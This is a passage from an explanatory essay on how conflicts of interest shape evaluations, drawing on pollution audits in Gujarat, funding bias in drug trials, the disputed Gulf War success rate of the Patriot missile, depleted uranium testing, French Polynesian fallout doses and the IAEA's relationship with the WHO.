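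There is some evidence about individual parts of the reform. The bonus for accuracy began only in the second year. At that point, the pollution readings that auditors reported under the reform rose abruptly, by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. Reported pollution had been falling until then, probably because factories were cleaning up. This suggests that the bonus helped. But its timing was not randomised, and more audit firms worked under the reform in the second year than in the first, so the jump may also have had other causes.

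The evidence on back-checks is more tentative. After a recent back-check, firms reported more accurately at factories under the old system, where they had not expected any checking. A recent back-check made no difference at factories under the reform, where back-checks were already routine.

Extra income from higher fees can't alone explain the change, because firms that worked under both systems reported differently under each, even though their total income was the same whichever factory they were visiting. The higher fee may still have mattered by giving auditors more to lose if a back-check exposed them.

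The researchers also argue that the parts depend on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, they could look for lenient ones even if a central fund paid the fees, and back-checks would have to outweigh the business that auditors gain from a reputation for leniency. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could keep the higher fee and take a bribe as well. This reasoning is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and the Gujarat results are not evidence that a central fund would work on its own.

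A parallel trial suggests that more scrutiny alone is not enough to cut pollution. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to the study's funder, describes how retired staff of the regulator roughly doubled official inspections at randomly chosen factories, from two a year to four. The inspections led to more citations for violations but no significant fall in pollution; the preliminary estimate was a fall of about 0.1 standard deviations. The researchers thought sanctions were still too many steps away from an inspection to worry the factories. However, neither trial was precise enough to establish that better audits cut pollution more than extra inspections did.

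### Drug and device trials

Medicine offers far more data, although nobody has assigned sponsors to trials at random. Many researchers have looked for a funding effect, in which sponsored studies favour their sponsors more often than other studies of the same question do. In 2017 Cochrane, which reviews medical research, combined 75 papers on this effect in studies of drugs and medical devices. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers compare more than 8,000 trials.

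Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report effectiveness results that favoured the sponsor's product (95% confidence interval for the risk ratio: 1.17 to 1.37). If 60% of other studies were favourable, for example, about 76% of industry-sponsored studies would be. Industry-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

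The reviewers could conclude almost nothing about harms because only four papers had usable data. The confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so industry-sponsored studies might report favourable safety results anywhere from about two-thirds as often as other studies to nearly three times as often.

Lower trial quality does not explain the difference. Cochrane found no detectable difference between the two groups of studies on the usual signs of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, whether they could foresee the next assignment and how many patients they lost track of. Industry-sponsored studies did better on blinding, the practice of keeping patients and researchers unaware of who receives which treatment. However, their conclusions matched their results less often than those of other studies, with a ratio of 0.83, so part of the effect lay in how authors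 described their findings. Cochrane concluded that there was an industry bias that standard quality assessments could not explain.

The comparison alone cannot support a conclusion that strong. Companies may sponsor trials of drugs that really do work better, and the pooled ratios do not hold the drug constant.

The results of more recent studies are mixed. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* reports positive main results in 85% of industry-funded trials and 67% of others. Among trials that compared a drug with another active treatment, the figures were 85% and 71%, and among those with a placebo or no comparison they were 89% and 80%. Neither of these smaller gaps was statistically significant, perhaps because the choice of comparison explains part of the overall gap, or because there were fewer trials in each group.

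In heart medicine, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no association between industry funding and the size of a treatment's effect. But industry had funded 88% of the trials, and the authors warned that they might have missed a difference because they had so few other trials to compare.

Even among industry-funded trials, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded by industry alone and 80% of those funded jointly with others. *Scoping Review of Published Oncology Meta-analyses in High-Impact Oncology Journals* found a similar association among cancer meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. It suggests that meta-analyses may be especially open to influence because their authors choose both the topic and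 the methods. But companies may also prefer to fund and consult researchers who work on promising drugs, so neither association establishes that industry involvement causes favourable results.

### Do sponsors simply back likelier winners?

Tamar Oostrom, an economist at Ohio State University, tested this by comparing trials that studied the same two drugs but had different funders. For example, Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and then funded trials that compared it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

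Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, extended the comparison to 509 published randomised, double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. She compared how each drug performed against the same competitor with and without its manufacturer's involvement, so a company's preference for better drugs or weaker competitors could not produce a difference.

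The manufacturer's involvement raised a drug's reported effectiveness by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the average advantage (0.35) that a drug had over the placebo or the weakest drug in its trial. A sponsored drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to come first in its trial, compared with an average of 39%. Oostrom confirmed that companies test more effective drugs and choose weaker competitors for them. The objection to simple comparisons such as Cochrane's is therefore correct, but these choices explain only part of the funding effect.

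The effect was also larger when Oostrom compared only industry-funded trials with each other. Sponsorship raised a drug's advantage by 83% in that comparison, against 39% in the drug pairs for which some trials had no industry funding. This makes sense if the financial interest itself matters, because rival companies each want their own drug to win, while a university may not care which does.

Some doubts remain. Companies tend to run their trials earlier in a drug's life. Unusually good early results may have helped the drug win approval, and later results may then fall back towards the average. When Oostrom used only trials from after approval, the effect was about 15% smaller but still significant. For antipsychotics alone, she had too little data to distinguish the effect from zero. She also could not observe some features of the trials, such as how willing patients were to keep taking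 their medicine.

The effect was not explained by the differences she could observe, including dose, length and the patients' age and initial illness. Selective publication seems to have mattered more. Trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published, and this link was weaker for drugs without a sponsor.

Oostrom estimated how much of the effect came from missing trials by using 77 unpublished trials whose results had become available. Adding each of them once reduced the effect by 20%. Many more trials are probably missing, because she had results for only 23%, or about one in four, of 163 suitable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If each available unpublished trial stands for four like it, the effect falls by about half. If every trial in her sample, published or not, stands for four, it falls by about 90%. These two larger figures assume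 that the missing trials resemble the unpublished ones she had, and they have wide margins of error.

This would also help explain why Cochrane's quality checks did not account for the industry bias. The checks assess each trial separately, so a trial can score well on all of them even if its sponsor has left others unpublished.

### Factory audits and credit ratings

Many Western brands require suppliers to follow codes of conduct on matters such as working conditions, and private auditors visit factories to check. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied what influences the auditors' findings. A summary by Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021) describes nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers worldwide. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did.

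Less experienced teams, less trained teams, all-male teams and teams that had visited the supplier before also reported fewer violations. In *Monitoring the Monitors*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2014) interpreted this as evidence that experience, training and the presence of women make audits more stringent. An audit manager who wanted fewer violations reported could therefore send inexperienced auditors or last year's team, without telling them to be lenient.

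These audits had no equivalent of Gujarat's back-checks, though, and a higher count of violations is not necessarily more accurate. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may run better factories, and a team may find fewer violations on its second visit because the factory fixed the problems found on the first. The patterns are unlikely to be due to chance, given the number of audits, but these other explanations remain possible.

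The evidence on credit ratings is closer to a controlled comparison. Duflo and colleagues describe work by Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. Different methods could also lead the agencies to disagree, but would not obviously lead them to disagree more about more valuable customers.

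Griffin and Tang (2011) studied how a single agency rated collateralised debt obligations, which are investments built from pools of loans or other debts. The team that monitored existing ratings made more accurate judgements than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Differences between agencies can't explain this result, but the teams had different jobs as well as different incentives.

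An earlier draft of *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012) cites an International Monetary Fund figure that 80% of the collateralised debt obligations Standard & Poor's rated AAA, its top grade, between 2005 and 2007 had fallen below investment grade by mid-2009. This does not measure the effect of charging issuers, because a housing crash would have proved some honest forecasters wrong too, and the figure includes no comparison with an agency that investors paid.

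### Reputation, the costs of suspicion and the critics' own interests

Auditors in Gujarat had reason to protect their reputations. They could lose their certificates, and Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that a reputation for accuracy let them charge more, but neither incentive prevented widespread false reporting. According to the 2012 draft, many of the auditors whom the regulator regarded most highly said they had cut back or closed their audit business to concentrate on consulting. If accurate auditors leave because competitors undercut them, the reputation of those who remain offers little protection against false reporting.

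Reputation may work better where a few well-known evaluators depend on it. Duflo and colleagues accept this, but point out that recent American experience gives little reason to rely on reputation without regulation. Their experiment on small audit firms in Gujarat can't show how a famous laboratory or a large accountancy firm would behave.

Lisa Rosenbaum warned in her 2015 essays that fear of criticism could lead people to abandon useful work with industry. None of these studies measured that loss, because they examined only trials and audits that took place. Oostrom's background figures suggest that the loss could be large. Industry funds an estimated 70% of clinical trials, and a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average. A reader who ignored every sponsored trial would lose most of the evidence, and other funders could not easily replace it.

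Oostrom's estimates suggest that readers should discount sponsored results substantially, but less when researchers registered a public plan for the trial in advance, because the effect was smaller in those trials. There is some evidence that doctors already discount industry-funded trials, but nobody has established whether they do so by the right amount.

Academic scientists have their own conflict of interest, because they benefit from striking results, yet researchers often use their studies as the baseline for measuring the funding effect. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal studies of these cholesterol-lowering drugs showed larger benefits when industry had not paid for them. But conclusions were favourable in 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies, compared with 21 of the 28 others,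 although that difference could be chance. If academics also exaggerate, comparing industry studies with theirs understates how far the industry studies depart from the truth. The comparison may even make industry look more cautious, as it did for the size of the benefits in the animal studies.

Oostrom's method avoids some of this problem, because an academic who wants a dramatic result can get it from either drug, while a manufacturer needs its own drug to do better. But she did not try to measure academic or ideological interests, and the other studies don't sort evaluators by whether they have campaigned against an industry or built a career on criticising it. The data therefore can't show whether critics distort their findings as much as sponsors do. Even the Gujarat researchers evaluated a reform they had helped design, and they probably hoped it would succeed. Random assignment and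 the colleges' separate readings limited how much that preference could affect the result.

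## What happens when a military assesses its own weapons?

Nobody can repeat a battle to check how a weapon performed, the way the engineering colleges in Gujarat could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney ten days later. The military's own units usually hold the recordings and the debris, and its programme office and the manufacturer employ most of the people who understand the equipment. Secrecy rules can keep outsiders away from both the evidence and the experts. The military may also have a programme to defend in the next budget, or may owe compensation if the weapon has made people ill.

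This near-monopoly on data and expertise makes errors in a military's results hard to detect, though it doesn't show that the results are wrong. Outsiders have to work with poorer data, and the military can then reject their findings for that reason. The dispute over the Patriot missile followed this course for years.

### The Patriot in the Gulf War

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system made by Raytheon. Engineers designed it to shoot down aircraft and later modified it to stop short-range ballistic missiles. Its interceptor explodes near the target and sprays metal pellets, which are lethal to a missile within about 5 to 10 metres.

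In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot faced an Iraqi version of the Soviet Scud missile, with a lighter warhead and longer fuel tanks. It flew faster than the missiles Patriot's engineers had planned for and tended to break up as it fell, so the warhead came down among debris. About 80 Scuds landed in or near Israel and Saudi Arabia, according to Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999), in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, a review by members of a panel appointed by the American Physical Society. Patriot units fired at about 44 of them.

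On 15 February 1991 President George H. W. Bush said at the Raytheon plant, "Forty-two Scuds engaged, 41 intercepted!" (The Christian Science Monitor, *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*, 1992). The Army put the Patriot missile's overall success rate at 96% that March, then lowered it to 69% in May 1991 and to 59% in April 1992, where it stayed.

The Army commissioned these assessments from the office that ran the Patriot programme. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* (1992), nine officials from that office and related Army offices did the work with staff from Raytheon, which the Army had paid $520,000 for analysis by April 1992. Both the Army and Raytheon had a stake in the result. In *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (1992), written for the Congressional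 Research Service, Hildreth noted that Patriot's apparent success had helped to justify requests for money to improve it and for more spending on missile defence generally.

The assessors had little recorded data. Patriot crews did not routinely run data recorders, apparently because the Army feared that recorders might cause malfunctions. Operators could print the radar track by pressing a button, but few did so under fire. Hildreth found such printouts for only about 20% of the warheads that the Army claimed to have destroyed, and they showed a Patriot detonating on its target in only one case. For much of the rest, the Army relied on people's memories.

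Hildreth gave an example of how unreliable such memories can be. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down. One operator pressed the wrong button 23 times but afterwards reported pressing the right one a few times. Investigators discovered the error only because there was a recording from the ship's radar.

### What the auditors found

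Richard Davis of the General Accounting Office (GAO) told Congress in April 1992 that the evidence did not support the programme manager's claim of about 70% success. According to *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), one of the two documents behind the claim was a spreadsheet that an Army training command had compiled from telephone calls. In several entries, crews had reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. Other entries listed a warhead as destroyed although the notes described the Scud as diverted. The official responsible for the spreadsheet was not surprised, and said he had kept it to follow events in the Gulf and had never intended it as an analysis of performance.

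The other document was a draft report on ground damage. It covered only about a third of the engagements in Saudi Arabia, and it relied on one engineer who had spent 24 days there. He reached each site days or weeks after the impact, and by then soldiers or residents had often filled in the crater and removed the debris. One photograph in the draft supposedly showed a warhead that a Patriot had disabled, but the object was a fuel tank.

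The draft also assumed that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead unless someone found warhead damage on the ground. Some units had never looked for damage. The House committee pointed out that many of the Scuds the Army counted as kills fell in the desert, the sea or thinly populated areas. Some Scuds also broke up and landed as duds without a Patriot being fired at them. If a Patriot had exploded near one of those, the Army would have cited the dud as evidence of success.

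This method could produce a high figure without anyone lying. The House committee blamed the early errors mainly on the confusion of war, poor searches for damage and a misleading signal from Patriot's computer. The signal recorded a "probable kill" even if the warhead had exploded at up to six times the distance at which it was effective. The committee thought that many of the people who made false claims, including the president, had probably believed them.

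Davis also reported that the programme office had already recognised weaknesses in its assessment and begun to revise it. The office dropped the spreadsheet, collected more records from individual units and sent a team to Israel, where officials had reached much lower figures.

### How the definition moved the number

The wartime figures counted "intercepts". According to Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003), an intercept meant that a Patriot had come within lethal range of a Scud and the Patriot's fuse had gone off, whether or not the Scud was destroyed.

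The later assessments used stricter terms, which Hildreth's report defines. A "warhead kill" meant that the Patriot had destroyed the warhead or turned it into a dud, and a "mission kill" meant that it had diverted the Scud, with no significant damage in the defended area. The Army's revised assessment put the success rate at 70% in Saudi Arabia, where there were about 28 engagements, and 40% in Israel, where there were about 16. Together, that is roughly 26 successes out of 44, or 59%. Sullivan and colleagues divide the 26 into 22 warhead kills and four mission kills.

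The Army also graded its confidence in each result, and it had high confidence in only about 11 warhead kills. A deputy programme manager explained that "high confidence" meant the Army was more confident of these kills than of the others, not that it was certain of them. GAO's September 1992 review, *Operation Desert Storm*, found strong evidence for about four of these kills, such as Patriot fragments or fragment holes in a recovered Scud.

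| What counts as a success | Engagements, out of about 44 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead destroyed or disabled, or Scud harmlessly diverted, at any level of confidence | 26 | 59% |
| Warhead destroyed or disabled, at any level of confidence | 22 | 50% |
| Warhead destroyed or disabled, with the Army's high confidence | about 11 | 25% |
| Warhead destroyed or disabled, with evidence that GAO considered strong | about 4 | 9% |

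All four rates describe the same engagements. The drop from 59% to 50% comes from a narrower definition of success, and the rest of the decline comes from a higher standard of proof.

GAO concluded that the Army had not collected the data needed to establish the true rate at which Patriots destroyed Scuds. Slate misread the lowest rate as a finding that Patriots had destroyed only 9% of the Scuds they engaged. It is a mistake to count the unproven cases as failures, just as it was a mistake for the Army to count cases without known damage as successes.

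The success rate also depended on whether it was calculated per Scud or per Patriot fired. US forces fired 158 Patriots, about six for each success even on the Army's figures. According to the House committee, they fired at least 45% of them at debris or false targets. The deputy programme manager told Davis that the number of missiles fired was irrelevant to effectiveness, and Davis disagreed. Each had a point, because people in a city under attack need to know whether the Scud will get through, while a commander with a limited stock also needs to know how many Patriots it takes to stop one.

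Israel applied a harsher test, counting any explosion on the ground as a failure. During the war its forces studied Patriot's performance, partly to stop wasting missiles on debris. Their teams inspected impact sites quickly, which was easier in and around Tel Aviv than in the Saudi desert. Moshe Arens, Israel's wartime defence minister, and Dan Shomron, its military chief of staff, later said that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. Israel used Patriot but did not make it, so it had a strong practical reason to want an accurate figure. But its government has not published the studies, and outsiders know of them mainly through interviews and testimony.

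### Measuring misses from television footage

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started the public dispute with an article in the winter of 1991–92. He compared damage in Israel before and after Patriot's arrival and found somewhat more afterwards. The difference was not statistically significant, but he argued that the result was incompatible with a 96% success rate. He and his MIT colleague George Lewis then turned to night-time footage shot by television crews from hotel roofs, a source the Army did not control.

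The footage had limits. An ordinary video camera takes 30 frames a second, and a Scud at high altitude travels nearly 70 metres between frames. A single camera also gives a flat picture, so it can't establish the exact distance between two objects. Lewis and Postol (1993), in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, therefore looked for misses so wide that these limits could not matter, rather than trying to measure near misses.

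They measured in units of the distance the Scud moved between frames, which Sullivan and colleagues call the jump distance. In the first frame to show the Patriot's fireball, they measured the gap between the fireball and the object they took to be the warhead. The Patriot had exploded at some unknown moment since the previous frame, so the Scud could have moved by up to one jump after the explosion. If the gap is *N* jumps, the true miss distance is therefore at least *N* − 1 jumps. A slanted view can only make the gap look shorter, which strengthens the conclusion.

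Lewis and Postol called an attempt a clear miss only if the gap was three jumps or more. For a Scud that jumped about 67 metres between frames, this means a miss of at least about 130 metres, far beyond the 5 to 10 metres at which the pellets are lethal. By this rule, 24 of 32 attempts were clear misses. In the other eight, the fireball covered the Scud, so a hit was possible.

For those eight, and for another 12 Scuds with less complete footage, they used other evidence, including damage reports and flashes on the ground that they interpreted as exploding warheads. They scored 29 engagements in all, two of which may be duplicates. They found no warhead kills and 28 failures, and they were unsure about one Scud that may have landed outside the defended area.

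These results contradict the Army's, even without knowing how the Army scored each engagement. The Army counted 18 failures in 44 engagements. Sullivan and colleagues counted at least 26 failures in the videos, even after removing the possible duplicates and the doubtful case.

### The replies to Postol

The Army commissioned its own missile range at White Sands to study the footage, and the range concluded that nobody could learn anything useful about Patriot from it. Sullivan and colleagues called this study "cursory at best". It had relied almost entirely on edited newscasts, while Lewis and Postol had sought out uncut tapes.

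Peter Zimmerman, a physicist then at a Washington research institute, told Congress that video would always show a Patriot exploding behind its target, so a kill would look like a miss. Cameras do cause this effect, but the delay can account for one jump at most, and Lewis and Postol required three. Zimmerman's estimate of the fireballs' size also made the misses look smaller, and he withdrew it in 1993.

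GAO did not side with Postol either. A senior minority member of the House committee asked it to examine his evidence, and *Postol's Video Analysis* (GAO, 1992) reported that the tapes were too poor to establish how many Scuds Patriot had hit or missed. GAO relied on experts from universities, government and industry rather than analysing the videos itself, and its interviewees included people from the firms that built and tested Patriot.

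The most detailed reply was *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (1999), by Zimmerman and two Raytheon engineers, Stein and Kantelis. They argued that Postol and Lewis had set so many conditions for success that Patriot could hardly have met them without disintegrating a Scud. They accepted eight failures, in which the Scud had caused extensive damage on the ground. Their main objection was to the scores based on ground flashes, which by their count made up 12 of the 29. They argued that a Scud hits the ground so fast that the impact alone can produce a bright flash, and that tests of a missile with no explosive in it had produced similar flashes.

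Sullivan and colleagues had inferred from the Army's report of only four duds that nearly every Scud must have exploded on landing. Stein and colleagues answered that the Army used "dud" only for warheads intact enough to identify, and that small craters showed that other warheads had failed to explode. They added that searchers had recovered Scud debris with Patriot parts or Patriot fragment holes in it from two engagements where the videos showed only clear misses. The physicists' panel could not check such claims case by case because the Army's scores for individual engagements were secret.

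Whether the two sets of figures flatly contradict each other therefore depends heavily on how one interprets the flashes. If we count only the failures that rest on ground damage or clear misses, at most 14 remain, which is compatible with the Army's 18. But for the Army's total to be right, Patriot must then have succeeded in 26 of the other 30 engagements, or 87%. That is hard to believe of a system that failed in all 14 cases with the better evidence.

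Sullivan and colleagues thought a new analysis was extremely unlikely to overturn the finding that Patriot performed very poorly. One of the six, O'Dean Judd, doubted whether the bright objects in the footage were the warheads, though he supported the overall conclusions. Postol had publicly committed himself to a low success rate before he analysed the tapes, so his reputation was also at stake. However, other people could check his reasoning because all his data were public.

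The American Physical Society offered in March 1994 to combine the videos with the Army's secret data in a single study, which might have settled much of the dispute. The Pentagon declined two months later, saying that another independent review would add little to its understanding of Patriot's performance and be of little use for future upgrades.

The official figure was still 59% when the panel published its review. According to Slate, William Cohen, the outgoing defence secretary, said in January 2001 that "the Patriot didn't work". By then the Army was moving to a different interceptor, so the old figure mattered less for defence planning. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a review of the air campaign, found that many claims by the Pentagon and manufacturers about other advanced weapons were also overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data or impossible to verify.

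Both sides agreed about the conflict of interest. Sullivan and colleagues concluded in their review that the programme office and the manufacturer should never be the only ones to study a new weapon's performance after a war, however honest and able they are. Stein and colleagues, two of whom worked for the manufacturer, agreed almost completely with the review's lessons. The review also praised the insiders for rewriting Patriot's software during the war within days of discovering problems, which an outside team could not have done.

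### Depleted uranium

An inflated figure protected the Patriot programme, whereas the British Ministry of Defence faced possible claims from its own former soldiers over depleted uranium. Depleted uranium is the dense, weakly radioactive metal left over from making nuclear fuel. American and British forces fired armour-piercing rounds made of it in the 1991 war, and American aircraft used it in the Balkans later in the decade. The rounds give off a fine dust when they strike armour, and many veterans blamed it for their illnesses. They did not trust the ministry to test them, since it had ordered the use of the weapon and would have to pay if the tests supported their claims.

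Some veterans went to private researchers instead. In 2002 Asaf Durakovic and colleagues reported in *Military Medicine* that they had found depleted uranium in the urine of 14 of 27 Gulf War veterans. The ministry had set up the Depleted Uranium Oversight Board in 2001, and its members included independent scientists and veterans' representatives. The ministry paid for the testing programme, but the board oversaw its design and the choice of laboratories.

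Everyone excretes a little natural uranium from food and water, so the total amount in a urine sample is weak evidence of exposure to weapons. The laboratories therefore also measured the ratio of uranium-238 to uranium-235, which is about 138 in natural uranium and about 500 in depleted uranium. If a tenth of the uranium in a veteran's urine came from weapons, the ratio would rise to about 149, which a good mass spectrometer can easily distinguish from 138. The laboratories had far less room for interpretation than the Army had in deciding what counted as an intercept.

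The board reported in 2007 that its programme had tested more than 400 volunteers and found depleted uranium in none of them. This independently supervised result agreed with the official view that few British troops had taken in significant amounts, and it contrasted sharply with the private tests. The samples were taken more than ten years after the Gulf War, so the body could have cleared a small dose. But Randall Parrish and colleagues, whose laboratory had worked on the board's tests, reported in 2008 that a similar method still detected depleted uranium in former workers at an American munitions plant more than 20 years after their exposure. The board's tests should therefore have detected a large intake of dust in the veterans. The result did not explain why the veterans were ill, which was what many of them most wanted to know.

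In the Balkans, the UN Environment Programme did the checking, although it has its own mandate. It could not start serious fieldwork in Kosovo until NATO disclosed where its aircraft had fired the rounds, which took about a year. In November 2000 its team visited 11 of the 112 sites NATO had listed. The laboratories that analysed the samples included a Swedish radiation institute, the University of Bristol and the Swiss defence laboratory at Spiez, which also analyses samples for chemical-weapons inspectors.

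Spiez was a defence laboratory, but Switzerland was not a member of NATO and had not fired the weapons, so the laboratory had military expertise without the same stake in the result. The mission found contamination close to where rounds had struck, but none across wide areas, and it judged the risk from radiation to be low. These findings broadly supported NATO's position, though the agency still recommended precautions. In Bosnia in 2002, it found traces of depleted uranium in drinking water at one site, at levels it considered very low.

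### Radiation doses in French Polynesia

France exploded 41 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere above two Polynesian atolls, Moruroa and Fangataufa, between 1966 and 1974. In 2006, the French atomic energy commission (CEA), which had developed the weapons, published the official estimates of how much radiation people on the inhabited islands had received from the fallout. The French compensation scheme came to rely on those estimates. Under the current rules, the state can reject a claim by showing that the person received a radiation dose of less than 1 millisievert in a year, the usual annual limit for public exposure to artificial sources.

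Nobody can measure those doses now, so researchers reconstruct them. They estimate how much radioactive material fell on an island, how long people spent outdoors, and what they ate and drank. The dose from drinking water, for example, is the litres a person drank multiplied by the radioactivity in each litre and by a standard factor for the harm it does in the body. Where the records are incomplete, someone has to choose values for these quantities.

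France declassified many of the test records in 2013. Sébastien Philippe, a researcher at Princeton University, examined them with the investigative outlet Disclose, which published the findings in 2021. In a 2022 article in *Science & Global Security*, Philippe, Sonya Schoenberger and Nabil Ahmed concluded that some doses could have been two to ten times the official estimates.

Two assumptions mattered especially. People in the Gambier Islands, which a 1966 test had contaminated, collected rainwater to drink. The official reconstruction gave this contaminated rainwater less weight than the new reconstruction did. In Tahiti, where most Polynesians lived, the researchers calculated that the 1974 Centaure test had left more radioactive material on the ground than the CEA had assumed. They estimated that about 110,000 people, or roughly 90% of the population at the time, could have received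 more than 1 millisievert in a year.

The compensation threshold makes these differences important, even though the higher doses were mostly modest. A person whose estimate rises from 0.6 to 1.2 millisieverts crosses the threshold. If many people are close to it, a defensible change in an assumption about rainwater or soil can decide thousands of claims.

The CEA stood by its figures, pointing out that experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency had reviewed its method before the dispute began. Those experts worked mainly from information that France had given them, so they could judge the calculations better than the data behind them. Philippe and his colleagues also depended on French measurements, since nobody else had taken comparable readings on the islands at the time. Declassification let outsiders challenge how the CEA had used its data, but they still lacked any measurements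 that the CEA and the military had not made.

In June 2025, a French parliamentary inquiry recommended that France apologise to the Polynesians and abolish the 1-millisievert threshold for compensation. Claimants would then no longer lose their cases because of an estimate from the organisation that built the bombs, though the change would not establish which doses were correct.

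## Are international agencies disinterested?

The French atomic energy commission defended its dose estimates by citing a review by experts the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had convened. International agencies often referee such disputes because they sell nothing, have no shareholders and answer to many governments, but they can still gain or lose from what they find.

The IAEA has a statutory duty to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy" to peace, health and prosperity, which is harder to fulfil if a nuclear accident has killed tens of thousands of people. Member governments fund the agency through compulsory dues and voluntary contributions, which they can reserve for projects they like. An agency can rarely enter a country uninvited, so the state under examination often decides when inspectors arrive and what they see. NATO similarly decided when the UN's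 depleted-uranium team was told where to look. Governments also nominate experts and lend staff. The IAEA's "cost-free experts" are paid for by a member government, and many will later return to a ministry or laboratory at home.

International agencies have a protection that the Army's Patriot office lacked, because their member governments usually want different things and a result slanted towards one will annoy another. But members who disagree may settle for wording that offends nobody, or for a question so narrow that everyone can accept the answer.

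### Did the IAEA silence the WHO?

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and spread radioactive fallout across Europe. Critics of nuclear power have long argued that the IAEA then kept the World Health Organization (WHO) from reporting the full harm. They cite a 1959 agreement between the two agencies. Jean Ziegler, a Swiss academic and then an adviser to the UN Human Rights Council, told the news agency IPS that under the agreement the WHO left the victims of nuclear accidents entirely to the IAEA.

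The text is milder than that. The IAEA's *Relations with Specialized Agencies* (1958) contains the version its board put forward, in which the WHO recognises that the IAEA has the "primary responsibility" for encouraging and coordinating the peaceful use of atomic energy. The same sentence preserves the WHO's right to concern itself with international health work, including research, "in all its aspects".

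The next clause, which critics quote most often, requires either agency to consult the other "with a view to adjusting the matter by mutual agreement" if it plans a programme on a subject in which the other has a substantial interest. A further clause lets either agency withhold information if releasing it would break a confidence. Both clauses apply equally to the two agencies. If the agencies cannot agree on a revision, either can end the agreement at the close of a year by giving six months' notice. IAEA records list similar agreements with five agencies besides the WHO, including those for labour, food and civil aviation.

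A duty to consult can still affect research, because WHO staff who expect the IAEA to object to a study may soften or drop it before anyone objects in writing. The Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, a German political foundation, argues that the two agencies do not cooperate on equal terms because their interests differ. NIRS (2000), an American anti-nuclear group, thought the IAEA should not study the health effects of accidents because it also promotes nuclear technology.

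The WHO has stated since 2001 that the agreement does not subordinate either agency to the other. The Independent reported that the WHO repeated this after its director-general, Margaret Chan, met protesters. Chan also promised to find out why the proceedings of a 2001 meeting on radiation and health had never been published.

The WHO's actions are better evidence than the wording. *1986-2016* (2016), a WHO update for the accident's thirtieth anniversary, describes a $20 million programme on Chernobyl's health effects that the WHO developed in 1991 at the request of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. Rebecca Harms, a German Green member of the European Parliament, quotes the Swiss doctor Michel Fernex in her foreword to Fairlie and Sumner's *The Other Report on Chernobyl (TORCH)* (2006). Fernex claimed that the IAEA designed this programme and that the WHO never published the proceedings of its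 1995 Chernobyl conference. The WHO says it published a selection of the conference papers in a special issue of its *Bulletin* in 1996. Fernex was partly right, because a selection is not the full proceedings.

However, WHO scientists also published findings that were awkward for the nuclear industry. In 1991 an international project under the IAEA, carried out at the Soviet government's invitation and with the WHO's participation, reported no illnesses that it could attribute directly to radiation among the residents it studied, but it did not cover evacuees or cleanup workers. The following year Keith Baverstock, of the WHO's European office, and colleagues reported in *Nature* that thyroid cancer was rising among children in Belarus. The WHO's own cancer agency later published a projection of Chernobyl deaths four times as high as the one in the IAEA's headlines. Both publications don't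 fit the claim that the WHO could not speak, though they can't rule out quieter influence on studies the WHO never began.

### Four projections of the Chernobyl death toll

In 2003 the IAEA, the WHO, six other UN bodies and the authorities of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine set up the Chernobyl Forum. The IAEA described the Forum's task as producing "authoritative consensual statements" on the accident's effects. According to the Chernobyl Forum (2005), the IAEA initiated it and convened the expert group on the environment, while the WHO convened the group on health.

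The three governments had competing interests of their own. A high toll would strengthen their case for foreign aid, but they were also paying benefits to millions of people. Harms notes that in 1992 Ukraine spent 15% of its state budget on the aftermath.

The Forum announced its results in September 2005 in a joint news release, WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005), which opened by stating that "up to 4000 people could eventually die" of radiation exposure. Fewer than 50 deaths had been directly attributed to radiation by then, so almost all of the 4,000 were projected.

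Such a projection multiplies the number of people exposed by their average dose in sieverts and by the number of fatal cancers expected per sievert. The product of the first two numbers is the collective dose, in person-sieverts. The risk per sievert comes mainly from studies of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, who received their doses almost instantly. Most projections assume that the risk falls in proportion to the dose, down to zero. On this assumption, 1 millisievert each to a million people causes as many cancers as 100 millisieverts each to 10,000 people.

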